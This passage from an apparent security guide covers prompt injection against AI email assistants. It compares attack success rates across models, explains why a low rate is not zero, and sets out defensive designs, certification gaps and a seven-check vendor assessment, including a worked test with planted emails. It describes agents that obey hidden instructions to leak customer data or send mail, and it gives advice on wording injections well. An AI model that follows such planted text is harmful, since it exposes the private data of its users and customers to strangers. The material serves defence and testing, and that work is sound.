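Recent developer reports use tests from Gray Swan, which makes comparison easier, though not straightforward. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results for 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results for a larger set of 1,810. Gray Swan has since launched its own public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report results from it.

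| Source of the figures | Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan tracker, late 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
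| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, so the 8.5% for Astra and the 2.0% for Opus 5 do not show which is safer. Comparisons within one source are more informative. In Anthropic's results, a tool running Luna was more than twice as likely to fail as one running Sol, a model from the same family. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the worst results in the tracker.

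OpenAI also reports an internal test in which Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the corresponding figure for GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's family. If the tests match, GPT-6 Sol obeys injected instructions about 14 times as often as Astra, 2.87% of the time compared with 0.21%.

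A third-party vendor can rarely claim a developer's best test result just because its tool uses that developer's model. The result applies most directly if the tool runs the same model version with the same safeguards. Anthropic ran Gray Swan's test without its own additional safeguards, so those results are a reasonable guide to what a vendor gets from the model alone. The 0% results for Claude in browser tests, described earlier, depended on probes and a classifier in Anthropic's own products, so a mail client that uses Opus 5 without them should not advertise 0%.

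Vendors may run a cheaper model, and some tools switch between models depending on the task. In a small experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues, 500 newly generated injections succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% of the time against GPT-5.2. Sending routine summaries to the smaller model could therefore undo much of the benefit of paying for the larger one.

These percentages describe what happens once a skilled attacker's text has reached the model, not the chance that a particular company will suffer an attack. Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests deliberately favour attackers, who can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times undetected.

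### Why a low rate is not zero

If each injection attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A 1% failure rate that would be excellent for a spam filter can therefore be poor for an agent that can send out private mail.

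Real attempts are not fully independent. The table shows how much this matters by comparing the formula with published measurements from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Anthropic. These measurements exclude the extra safeguards that Anthropic tested separately for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.

| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
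|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, controlling a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The measured figures are lower because successful attempts cluster in particular scenarios. In the Opus 5 test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario. About 7.5% of attempts worked in that scenario and none worked in the others, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the success rate in any scenario.

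A company can't easily tell whether its own tool resembles the 13 resistant scenarios, where an attacker who sends another hundred emails may gain nothing, or the vulnerable one, where a few dozen would probably be enough.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who gets a reply, as Zenity's researchers did from their replica of McKinsey's agent, can use it to improve the next message, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Many companies may also run the same product with the same model and settings, so wording that works on one will probably work on others. Later attempts are less likely to succeed if the vendor notices the early ones and blocks the wording or the sender.

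### Limiting what an obedient model can do

Removing a permission is the most dependable safeguard against attacks that rely on it. If the furniture company's summariser has no permission to send mail, attacks that try to make it send mail have a success rate of zero, whatever the model or wording. The company loses the feature that needed the permission, and the safeguard fails if another tool with wider access reads the summariser's output.

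A recipient allowlist lets a tool send mail only to approved addresses. For example, an internal assistant that can write only to colleagues could not forward the inbox to a stranger. An allowlist suits a sales team less well, because the team has to answer strangers. If the software automatically approves everyone who writes in, it also approves an attacker who does. A narrower rule might let the tool send new senders only standard text, as the acknowledgement step in the company's first invoice sorter did.

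Blocking images and web requests stops some leaks that don't require a click. Showing a link's full address before opening it, as Shortwave now does, gives the user a chance to notice a leak. An allowlist of web addresses fails if an attacker can receive data through one of the addresses on it, as Willison's account of Superhuman shows.

These controls don't stop a model from writing a false summary, and neither do the designs described next.

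### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

An ordinary agent reads an email and then decides what to do, so the email can influence the decision. Several designs prevent this by making the decision before the agent reads the email, or by leaving it to a model that never receives the email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes six such patterns. The table applies them to a mailbox.

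| Pattern | How it could work with email | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the user's request into a command from a fixed list and never receives the result | Nothing through the model, which reads no email |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any mail | Change the wording of a planned reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each email and returns only a restricted answer, such as "invoice" or "other" | Give its own email the wrong label |
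| Dual model | One model reads mail but has no functions; another calls functions and handles the text only by a placeholder name | Corrupt the text behind the placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any mail is read, and the program does the rest | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text from the context when later steps don't need it | Influence the step that does need it |

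*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, which combines a program written in advance with two models and a set of rules. Suppose a manager at the furniture company asks an assistant to send the delivery address in Priya's latest email to the warehouse. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send it. A reading model then extracts the address. The reading model can't call functions, and the program has no step for forwarding the price list, so an instruction in Priya's email to forward it has no effect.

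The email could still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and ordinary code checks these labels against the company's rules before each tool call. A rule could allow text from a customer's email to go to the warehouse but require approval if the email also supplied the recipient. Microsoft's FIDES is a related design, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as controlling the flow of information so that prevention does not depend on a model's judgement.

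On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the design, a loss of about one in 12 of the tasks the ordinary agent could finish. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. Some people want a mail assistant that can read a message and do whatever it asks. Those tasks are a particular problem for CaMeL because no one can write the program before reading the message.

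The guarantee covers only what the rules cover, so carelessly written rules provide little protection. A small vendor may also find writing the rules harder than switching to a better model. For a narrow job such as sorting invoices, a no-code automation with fixed steps provides much of the same protection without special software.

### What a confirmation step can and can't catch

A confirmation step is most useful when the malicious action looks out of place. PipeLeak's outgoing email, for example, would have looked out of place to an employee who had asked only for a review of a lead. Confirmation is less practical for an agent that answers strangers all day, as the dispute over PipeLeak showed.

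OpenAI has published figures on a related safeguard, a written policy that tells the model when to pause and ask the user. It gave its models deliberately confusing tasks in workplace applications, including email, and counted unintended outcomes such as leaked data and unauthorised messages, first without the policy and then with it.

| Model | Unintended outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
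|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate of data leaks for the older models but made little difference to Astra, whose rate went from 4.3% to 4.5%. The test was difficult because requests were ambiguous and permissions were complicated, so it measures accidents better than attacks. The policy is also an instruction to the model, so an injection that makes the model obey a stranger could make it skip the question too, but not a confirmation step that ordinary code enforces.

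The main weakness of asking a person for approval is that approving becomes a habit. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 30 times a day and one request in 5,000 is malicious. The user will see a malicious request about once every five and a half months, after approving thousands of legitimate ones. People respond by clicking without reading or by turning the requests off, as ERNW's researchers expected Shortwave's users to do. Auto Mode, which Heaton says became Claude Code's default in August 2026, replaces approval requests with an automatic check.

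Even a careful user can judge only what the tool displays. An approval request that says only "Send reply to customer?" doesn't show that the reply's third paragraph contains a confidential price. If a model describes its own action, an injection can influence that description too. Approval requests work better when ordinary code displays the actual recipient and the full text, including anything the formatting would hide, and when the tool does nothing until the user answers. In Notion's case, the browser had already sent the data when the approval request appeared.

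Asking users for approval less often also helps, because people are more likely to read a rare request. A design like CaMeL can use rules to allow routine actions and require approval only when, for example, private text is about to go to a new recipient.

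## What an assessment of an integration should check

A company choosing a mail-reading tool can rarely see which of these safeguards the vendor uses. It is more likely to see a marketplace badge or an audit report, and a vendor can get most of those without anyone testing its product with a prompt injection email.

### What existing reviews cover

| Review | What it mainly checks | Does it test for prompt injection? |
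|---|---|---|
| Google's assessment for restricted Gmail scopes | Web security, data handling and deletion | Its standard is older than the term; a separate AI assessment was still in development in May 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Certification | Penetration testing, permissions, operations and data handling | The flaws it names are conventional ones; its AI check is a review of documents |
| Salesforce's marketplace review | The product and the systems that customer data passes through | It has extra rules for AI agents, so ask what the reviewers tried |
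| Chrome Web Store review | The extension's code, permissions and stated purpose | Assume not |
| SOC 2 | The vendor's own controls, measured against general criteria | Only if the vendor made this one of its controls |

Developers whose apps need Google's security assessment must repeat it at least every 12 months, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*. The assessment is meant to verify that an app can handle data securely and delete it on request, according to Google's *Security Assessment*. Its requirements come from the Application Security Verification Standard, a general standard for web applications from the security foundation OWASP. *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)*, a page from Leviathan Security, which sells these assessments, refers to version 4.0 of the standard. OWASP published that version in 2019, three years before Willison coined the term "prompt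 injection". The App Defense Alliance, the industry body behind the assessment, was still developing an assessment for AI in May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026).

A pass doesn't rule out a deliberate back door either. The App Defense Alliance's *Update 03-29-2023* (2023) cut the requirements from 134 to 73 and dropped the search for back doors, partly because it would take a line-by-line reading of the code. The update also added a requirement to document the app's trust boundaries, components and significant data flows. A vendor that has passed should be able to give buyers that document.

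Microsoft requires a penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break into the product. Some findings fail an app automatically, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and any significant flaw that could readily expose a large amount of user data. A prompt injection flaw might fall into that last category, but only if the testers looked for one. For the AI check, an analyst compares the developer's answers with the file that describes the app to Microsoft 365, and approves the answers if they fit the app's expected behaviour.

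Microsoft's permission check is more useful against injection. Analysts compare the permissions an app requests with what it needs, and an app that requests too much fails automatically. This limits what a planted instruction can make the app do, but a tool that advertises sending mail can justify `Mail.Send` and pass. Microsoft 365 administrators can read a certified app's evidence in their admin centre unless the developer opts out.

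For a SOC 2 report, the vendor describes its system and controls, and an independent auditor examines whether the controls meet criteria for security and, if the vendor chooses, for areas such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers how they worked over a period. The criteria don't require a test for prompt injection.

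Several badges may rest on the same audit. Microsoft accepts a recent SOC 2 Type II report as evidence for some of its controls, and the App Defense Alliance's *CASA requirements* allows existing certifications to satisfy some of its controls.

Salesforce's review is the most likely of the five to address planted text. The company's *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions* sets extra requirements for products built on Agentforce. According to *Secure Your Agentforce Prompts*, also from Salesforce, the prompts in these products must not contain secrets or ask users for passwords. Reviewers usually decide what to test by tracing where data goes, according to Salesforce's *Required Materials for Security Review Submission*. A buyer should still ask the vendor which attacks the reviewers tried and how often those attacks succeeded, because requiring developers to reduce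 a risk doesn't show how much of it remains.

Approval by the Chrome Web Store does little to rule out even outright malicious code, since the store had given its "Featured" label to several of the fake AI extensions that Kahllon traced.

All these reviews cover products, but customers use those products to build many of the riskiest integrations themselves. Google's verification exempts apps that an organisation uses only internally. Even if a no-code service holds every certificate in the table, a support manager could use it to build an agent that no outsider has examined.

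OWASP's newer material on AI includes a list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, with prompt injection first. According to ReversingLabs (2025), a software security vendor, OWASP released a second list, for agents, in late 2025, along with a guide to testing AI systems. The agent list covers hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory, all of which appear in the email cases above. Microsoft advises developers in its marketplace to match their safeguards to OWASP's risks, for example by defining which tools an agent may call and under what conditions.

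Those lists name risks but don't set criteria for passing an assessment. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is closer to what a buyer needs because it sets requirements that an assessor can check, including some on prompt injection. The Cloud Security Alliance has also published guidelines for auditing companies that provide AI applications. A vendor that claims to "follow OWASP" should name the document, its version, the requirements tested and who tested them.

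### Seven checks, in order

Before writing any attacks on Comet, Trail of Bits mapped the assistant's tools and the paths by which data could move between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. A buyer can also map an integration before testing it. Most of these checks need only documents and a trial account, and a bad result on one can make a longer test unnecessary.

| Check | Question | Evidence to demand | Answer that should stop approval |
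|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Readers | Which tools read this mailbox, or copies of its mail? | Lists of connected apps, extensions, forwarding rules, CRM syncs and workflows | Nobody can produce a complete list |
| 2. Input | Which parts of a message reach the model? | The final prompt for a sample email | The vendor can't or won't show it |
| 3. Access | Which scopes does the tool hold, and whose credentials does it use? | The consent record, the connection's owner and the functions the model can call | The access is far wider than the job needs |
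| 4. Exits | How could data leave for an outsider? | Rules for recipients, images, links and web requests | A message can choose where other people's data goes, and no rule or person intervenes |
| 5. Actions | What happens without confirmation, and who can switch confirmation off? | A demonstration in which someone refuses an action | The tool takes harmful actions unasked, or any user can make it do so |
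| 6. Output | Where does the tool store its output, and which tools read it next? | A list of fields, files and tickets, with their readers | A tool with wider access treats the output as trusted |
| 7. Recovery | Could the company trace an incident, cut off access and get a flaw fixed? | A sample log, a trial revocation and the vendor's past disclosures | Nobody can connect an action to the email behind it, or nobody can cut off access quickly |

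The first check can start with the list of connected applications in a Google or Microsoft account, but that list omits extensions that rely on host permissions. Expense claims can reveal AI subscriptions that employees bought themselves. A shared mailbox needs a wider search because each colleague with access may have their own extension or assistant.

An assessor can use a harmless sample email to find out which parts of a message reach the model. The assessor puts a different nonsense word in the visible text, white-on-white text, an HTML comment, the plain-text version, a quoted reply and an attachment, then asks the vendor for the prompt the software built from the email and checks which words appear in it. The sample contains no instructions, so this test doesn't show whether the model would obey them.

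*Understanding Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-Integrated Workflows*, from NetSPI, which sells security testing, advises companies to log the final prompt in any case because it helps them investigate attacks. A vendor that considers its own instructions confidential can show only the part of the prompt that came from the email.

Heinzelmann and Port suggest treating any data a model can reach as available to everyone who can interact with the model. For a tool that reads mail sent to a published address, that means everyone with an email account. The assessor should therefore consider whether the company could tolerate a stranger using the connected account. If not, the company should narrow the tool's access before comparing how well different models ignore planted text.

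Without the vendor's help, an assessor can identify some of the places an integration can send data, because a browser's developer tools show the content security policy of any page. The assessor should check who can receive data at each domain the policy permits. The policy doesn't cover requests from the vendor's servers, so the vendor has to list those.

As well as reading about the confirmation step, an assessor should test it by refusing an action and checking that it didn't happen. Notion's assistant had already saved an edit by the time it asked for confirmation. The assessor should also find out whether users can click "Don't ask again", as Shortwave's could, or whether only an administrator can change the setting. NetSPI recommends explicit approval for anything riskier than drafting text, which is a sensible starting point for an assistant with one user but too strict for routine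 acknowledgements from a busy support desk.

The sixth check usually means asking two teams, and looking at whether the record shows that a note came from an outsider's email.

How long a vendor keeps its logs matters more here than for ordinary software. Microsoft 365 Certification requires vendors to keep 90 days of security logs, with 30 days immediately available, but an injected instruction can sit unread in a customer record for longer than that. The logs may also cover logins and malware alerts but not what the model read, so the assessor should ask for an example that links one email to the prompt, the tool calls and the result.

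The buyer can test revocation by withdrawing the tool's access and sending another email to check that it has stopped processing mail. This test is necessary even if the vendor promises in its documentation that revocation works.

A vendor with a published flaw isn't necessarily a worse choice than one without. Superhuman's quick response to PromptArmor's first report, for example, is useful evidence of how it would handle the next one. If a vendor has no published flaws, its product may be safe, or no one may have tested it. The assessor should ask what the vendor changed after each report and whether the people who found the flaw tested the fix.

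### A test with planted emails

A company can test whether a tool follows instructions from strangers by sending a harmless email that contains a traceable instruction. The terms of hosted services often restrict security testing. If the vendor's terms require permission, the company should get it in writing before testing, with the accounts, dates and methods named. The vendor's published policy for reporting flaws may already permit tests on the company's own account. If the vendor forbids the test and won't share results of its own, the company has no evidence of how the product handles instructions planted in email.

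The test needs a separate account containing only invented messages, contacts and customer records. It should have no connection to real mailboxes or databases, because a successful injection will do whatever the tool's functions allow. The model, permissions, confirmation rules and other settings should match those planned for actual use. For example, if sending is turned off, the test can't show what the tool would send.

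The planted instruction should produce a harmless result that wouldn't occur by chance. For a summariser, an out-of-place word in the summary is enough. Heinzelmann and Port used "duck" in their Shortwave tests, but an invented word is less likely to appear by chance. For an agent, the result could be an unusual label on a message. To test whether private data can leave, the company can give an invented customer a false phone number that appears nowhere else, then see whether the number turns up in a reply to another address that the company owns. Each email should use a different word or label, so that the company can trace a result to the email that caused it, even if the result appears weeks later in another tool.

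Testers should put more effort into wording the injected requests than into hiding them, because a test that uses only crude commands is likely to make the tool look safer than it is, as the results from Wu and colleagues suggest. They should write requests that sound like part of the tool's ordinary job and revise the ones that fail. They should also keep the earlier versions, because small changes can make a request more or less effective, as Trail of Bits found when it corrected its spelling.

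The set of messages should cover:

- visible instructions, and hidden ones in each part of the email that reaches the model;
- every access route, such as an extension, a connector and a CRM copy of the same message;
- background processing, where the email's arrival starts the tool, and requested reading, where a person asks for a summary or a search;
- messages that the user asks about directly, and messages that the tool has to find among others.

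When an injected instruction has no effect, testers also need to know whether the model ignored it or the software removed it first. If the final prompt shows that HTML comments never reach the model, two or three emails are enough to confirm this. Fifty more would lower the measured attack success rate without testing the model's resistance. Sending the same email without the instruction, for comparison, shows what the tool does anyway.

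Testers should run each message repeatedly, because the same text can produce different results. Before each run, they should start a new conversation and delete any saved memories and notes, because one successful injection could otherwise cause the next. They can then run a smaller set of messages without clearing anything, to find out whether an instruction persists.

A test result applies only to the configuration the company tested. Trail of Bits recommends building a library of attacks and running it regularly. The company should rerun its own library after any change to the model, the permissions, the functions, the way the tool extracts text, or the tools that read its output. Vendors can change models without customers noticing, so the contract should require the vendor to announce model changes. A short monthly rerun might catch a change the vendor didn't announce.

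### What a clean result shows

Suppose each run has the same probability *p* of success and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

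Sixty runs without a successful injection are therefore compatible with an attack success rate of nearly 5%. They also don't reliably distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one, since a tool that follows the instructions in 2% of planted emails would pass all 60 runs about 30% of the time.

The bound applies to the messages tested, in the proportions the testers used. If they try 12 kinds of message five times each and none succeeds, the 4.9% bound applies to the average success rate across all 12. Each kind has only five runs, so the bound for any one kind is 45%. Injections often succeed in clusters, as they did in Anthropic's computer-use test, and an attacker can keep using the one message that works. Running a few well-written messages many times is usually better than trying each message on a long list once or twice.

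Repeated runs may also not be independent, because some systems give almost the same answer every time they receive the same text. Sixty runs then provide little more information than one. Small changes to the surrounding mailbox, such as different names and other messages, make repeated runs more informative.

An integration that passes every test may still be vulnerable to a message the testers didn't try. A successful attack is easier to interpret, because if the testers can reproduce it, that proves the attack route exists.

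### Assessing a support inbox

Suppose the furniture company wants to automate how it handles email to its published support address, which receives about 40 messages a day. The support manager builds an agent on a no-code service connected to Microsoft 365. Each new email starts the agent, which can search the CRM, update customer records and send replies. The agent uses the manager's own connections. Her CRM login can open all 9,000 customer records, and the service can read and send mail from her own work mailbox as well as the support address.

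The service has a SOC 2 report and Microsoft 365 Certification. These help to show that its vendor protects stored data and login tokens, but they don't cover the agent that the manager built. An assessor works through the seven checks.

| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | The agent, the CRM's mail sync and one employee's browser extension | Pass, once the company has assessed or removed the extension |
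| Input | Visible text, white text and quoted replies reach the model; comments, the plain-text version and attachments don't | Pass |
| Access | Two mailboxes and every customer record | Stop |
| Exits | Email to any address, with text written by the model | Stop |
| Actions | Replies and record changes need no confirmation | Stop |
| Output | A free-text note that the CRM copilot reads as the company's own | Stop |
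| Recovery | 30 days of logs, including prompts and tool calls; access ended within minutes of a trial revocation | Pass, if the company exports the logs and keeps them for a year |

All four reasons to stop concern what happens if the model follows a stranger's instruction. White text alone is not one of them, because the stranger could put the same instruction in visible text.

The manager replies that the service uses a recent model and that the stops describe something that may never happen. The company gets the vendor's written permission and sets up a copy of the agent with a mailbox and 20 customers, all invented. The testers write one request for each of the three parts of an email that reach the model. In half the runs, the request is to include an invented word in the reply, and in the other half, another customer's phone number.

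These are the results, which are as fictional as the company:

| Where the request was | Invented word in the reply | Another customer's number in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Visible paragraph | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| White text | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Quoted reply | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

A tester then asks the CRM copilot to draft a follow-up to each of the 150 senders in the first group. The invented word appears in three drafts, each time because the agent had copied the request into its note.

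The manager points out that no customer's number leaked in 150 attempts. The upper bound on the leak rate is 2.0% for all the attempts together, but 5.8% for each of the three placements. At 5.8%, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have about a 70% chance of at least one success. The real rate may be far lower, and the model may well be more careful with phone numbers than with a harmless word, but the test can't establish either. The first column also shows that strangers can already change what the company sends to people.

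The assessor rejects the agent as built, and would do so even without the ten successes, because the agent could expose or alter any of 9,000 records by obeying a single email. The company would be relying entirely on the model to prevent that.

The company can keep most of the benefit with a narrower design:

- **Account:** A dedicated account replaces the manager's connections and can open only the support mailbox.
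- **Lookup:** The model loses its search function. A fixed step finds the customer record that matches the sender's address and gives the model only the status of that customer's orders.
- **Replies:** The software sends replies only to the address already in the record. Senders without a record receive standard text.
- **Records:** The model can choose a category from a fixed list. Its note goes in a separate field that the CRM copilot can't read.
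- **Confirmation:** Refunds, address changes and anything the model can't categorise go to a member of staff as a draft. Only an administrator can change this rule.

If a quarter of the emails need human review, staff check 10 drafts a day instead of 40 and are more likely to read each one properly.

The rule about replies deals with forged senders, because if an attacker writes in a real customer's name, the order status still goes to the real customer. But the attacker could also ask for a link to be included in the reply, and the customer would then receive a phishing link in a genuine email from the company. The software should therefore remove links to any site except the company's own, and hold messages that fail the usual checks on the sender's domain.

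After these changes, a planted instruction could still put its own ticket in the wrong category or produce an odd reply. It could no longer reach another customer's data, because that data never enters the context. The company can tolerate a few misfiled tickets, so the assessor repeats the test on the new design and then approves it.

Limiting the lookup is the most important change, since it removes the agent's access to the data worth stealing. It would not be enough alone, because an agent that can edit any record can still damage one without reading it. Sending only standard text would also prevent leaks by email, but planted text could still reach the copilot through the notes. The assessor would therefore refuse a version that kept either unrestricted editing or the copilot's access to the notes.

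The approval ends if anyone restores the search function, lets an email choose the reply address, gives the copilot access to the notes or adds a function that issues refunds without confirmation. Changing the model requires only a new test, because the limits on lookup, recipients and records would still hold even if the new model followed every instruction planted in an email.
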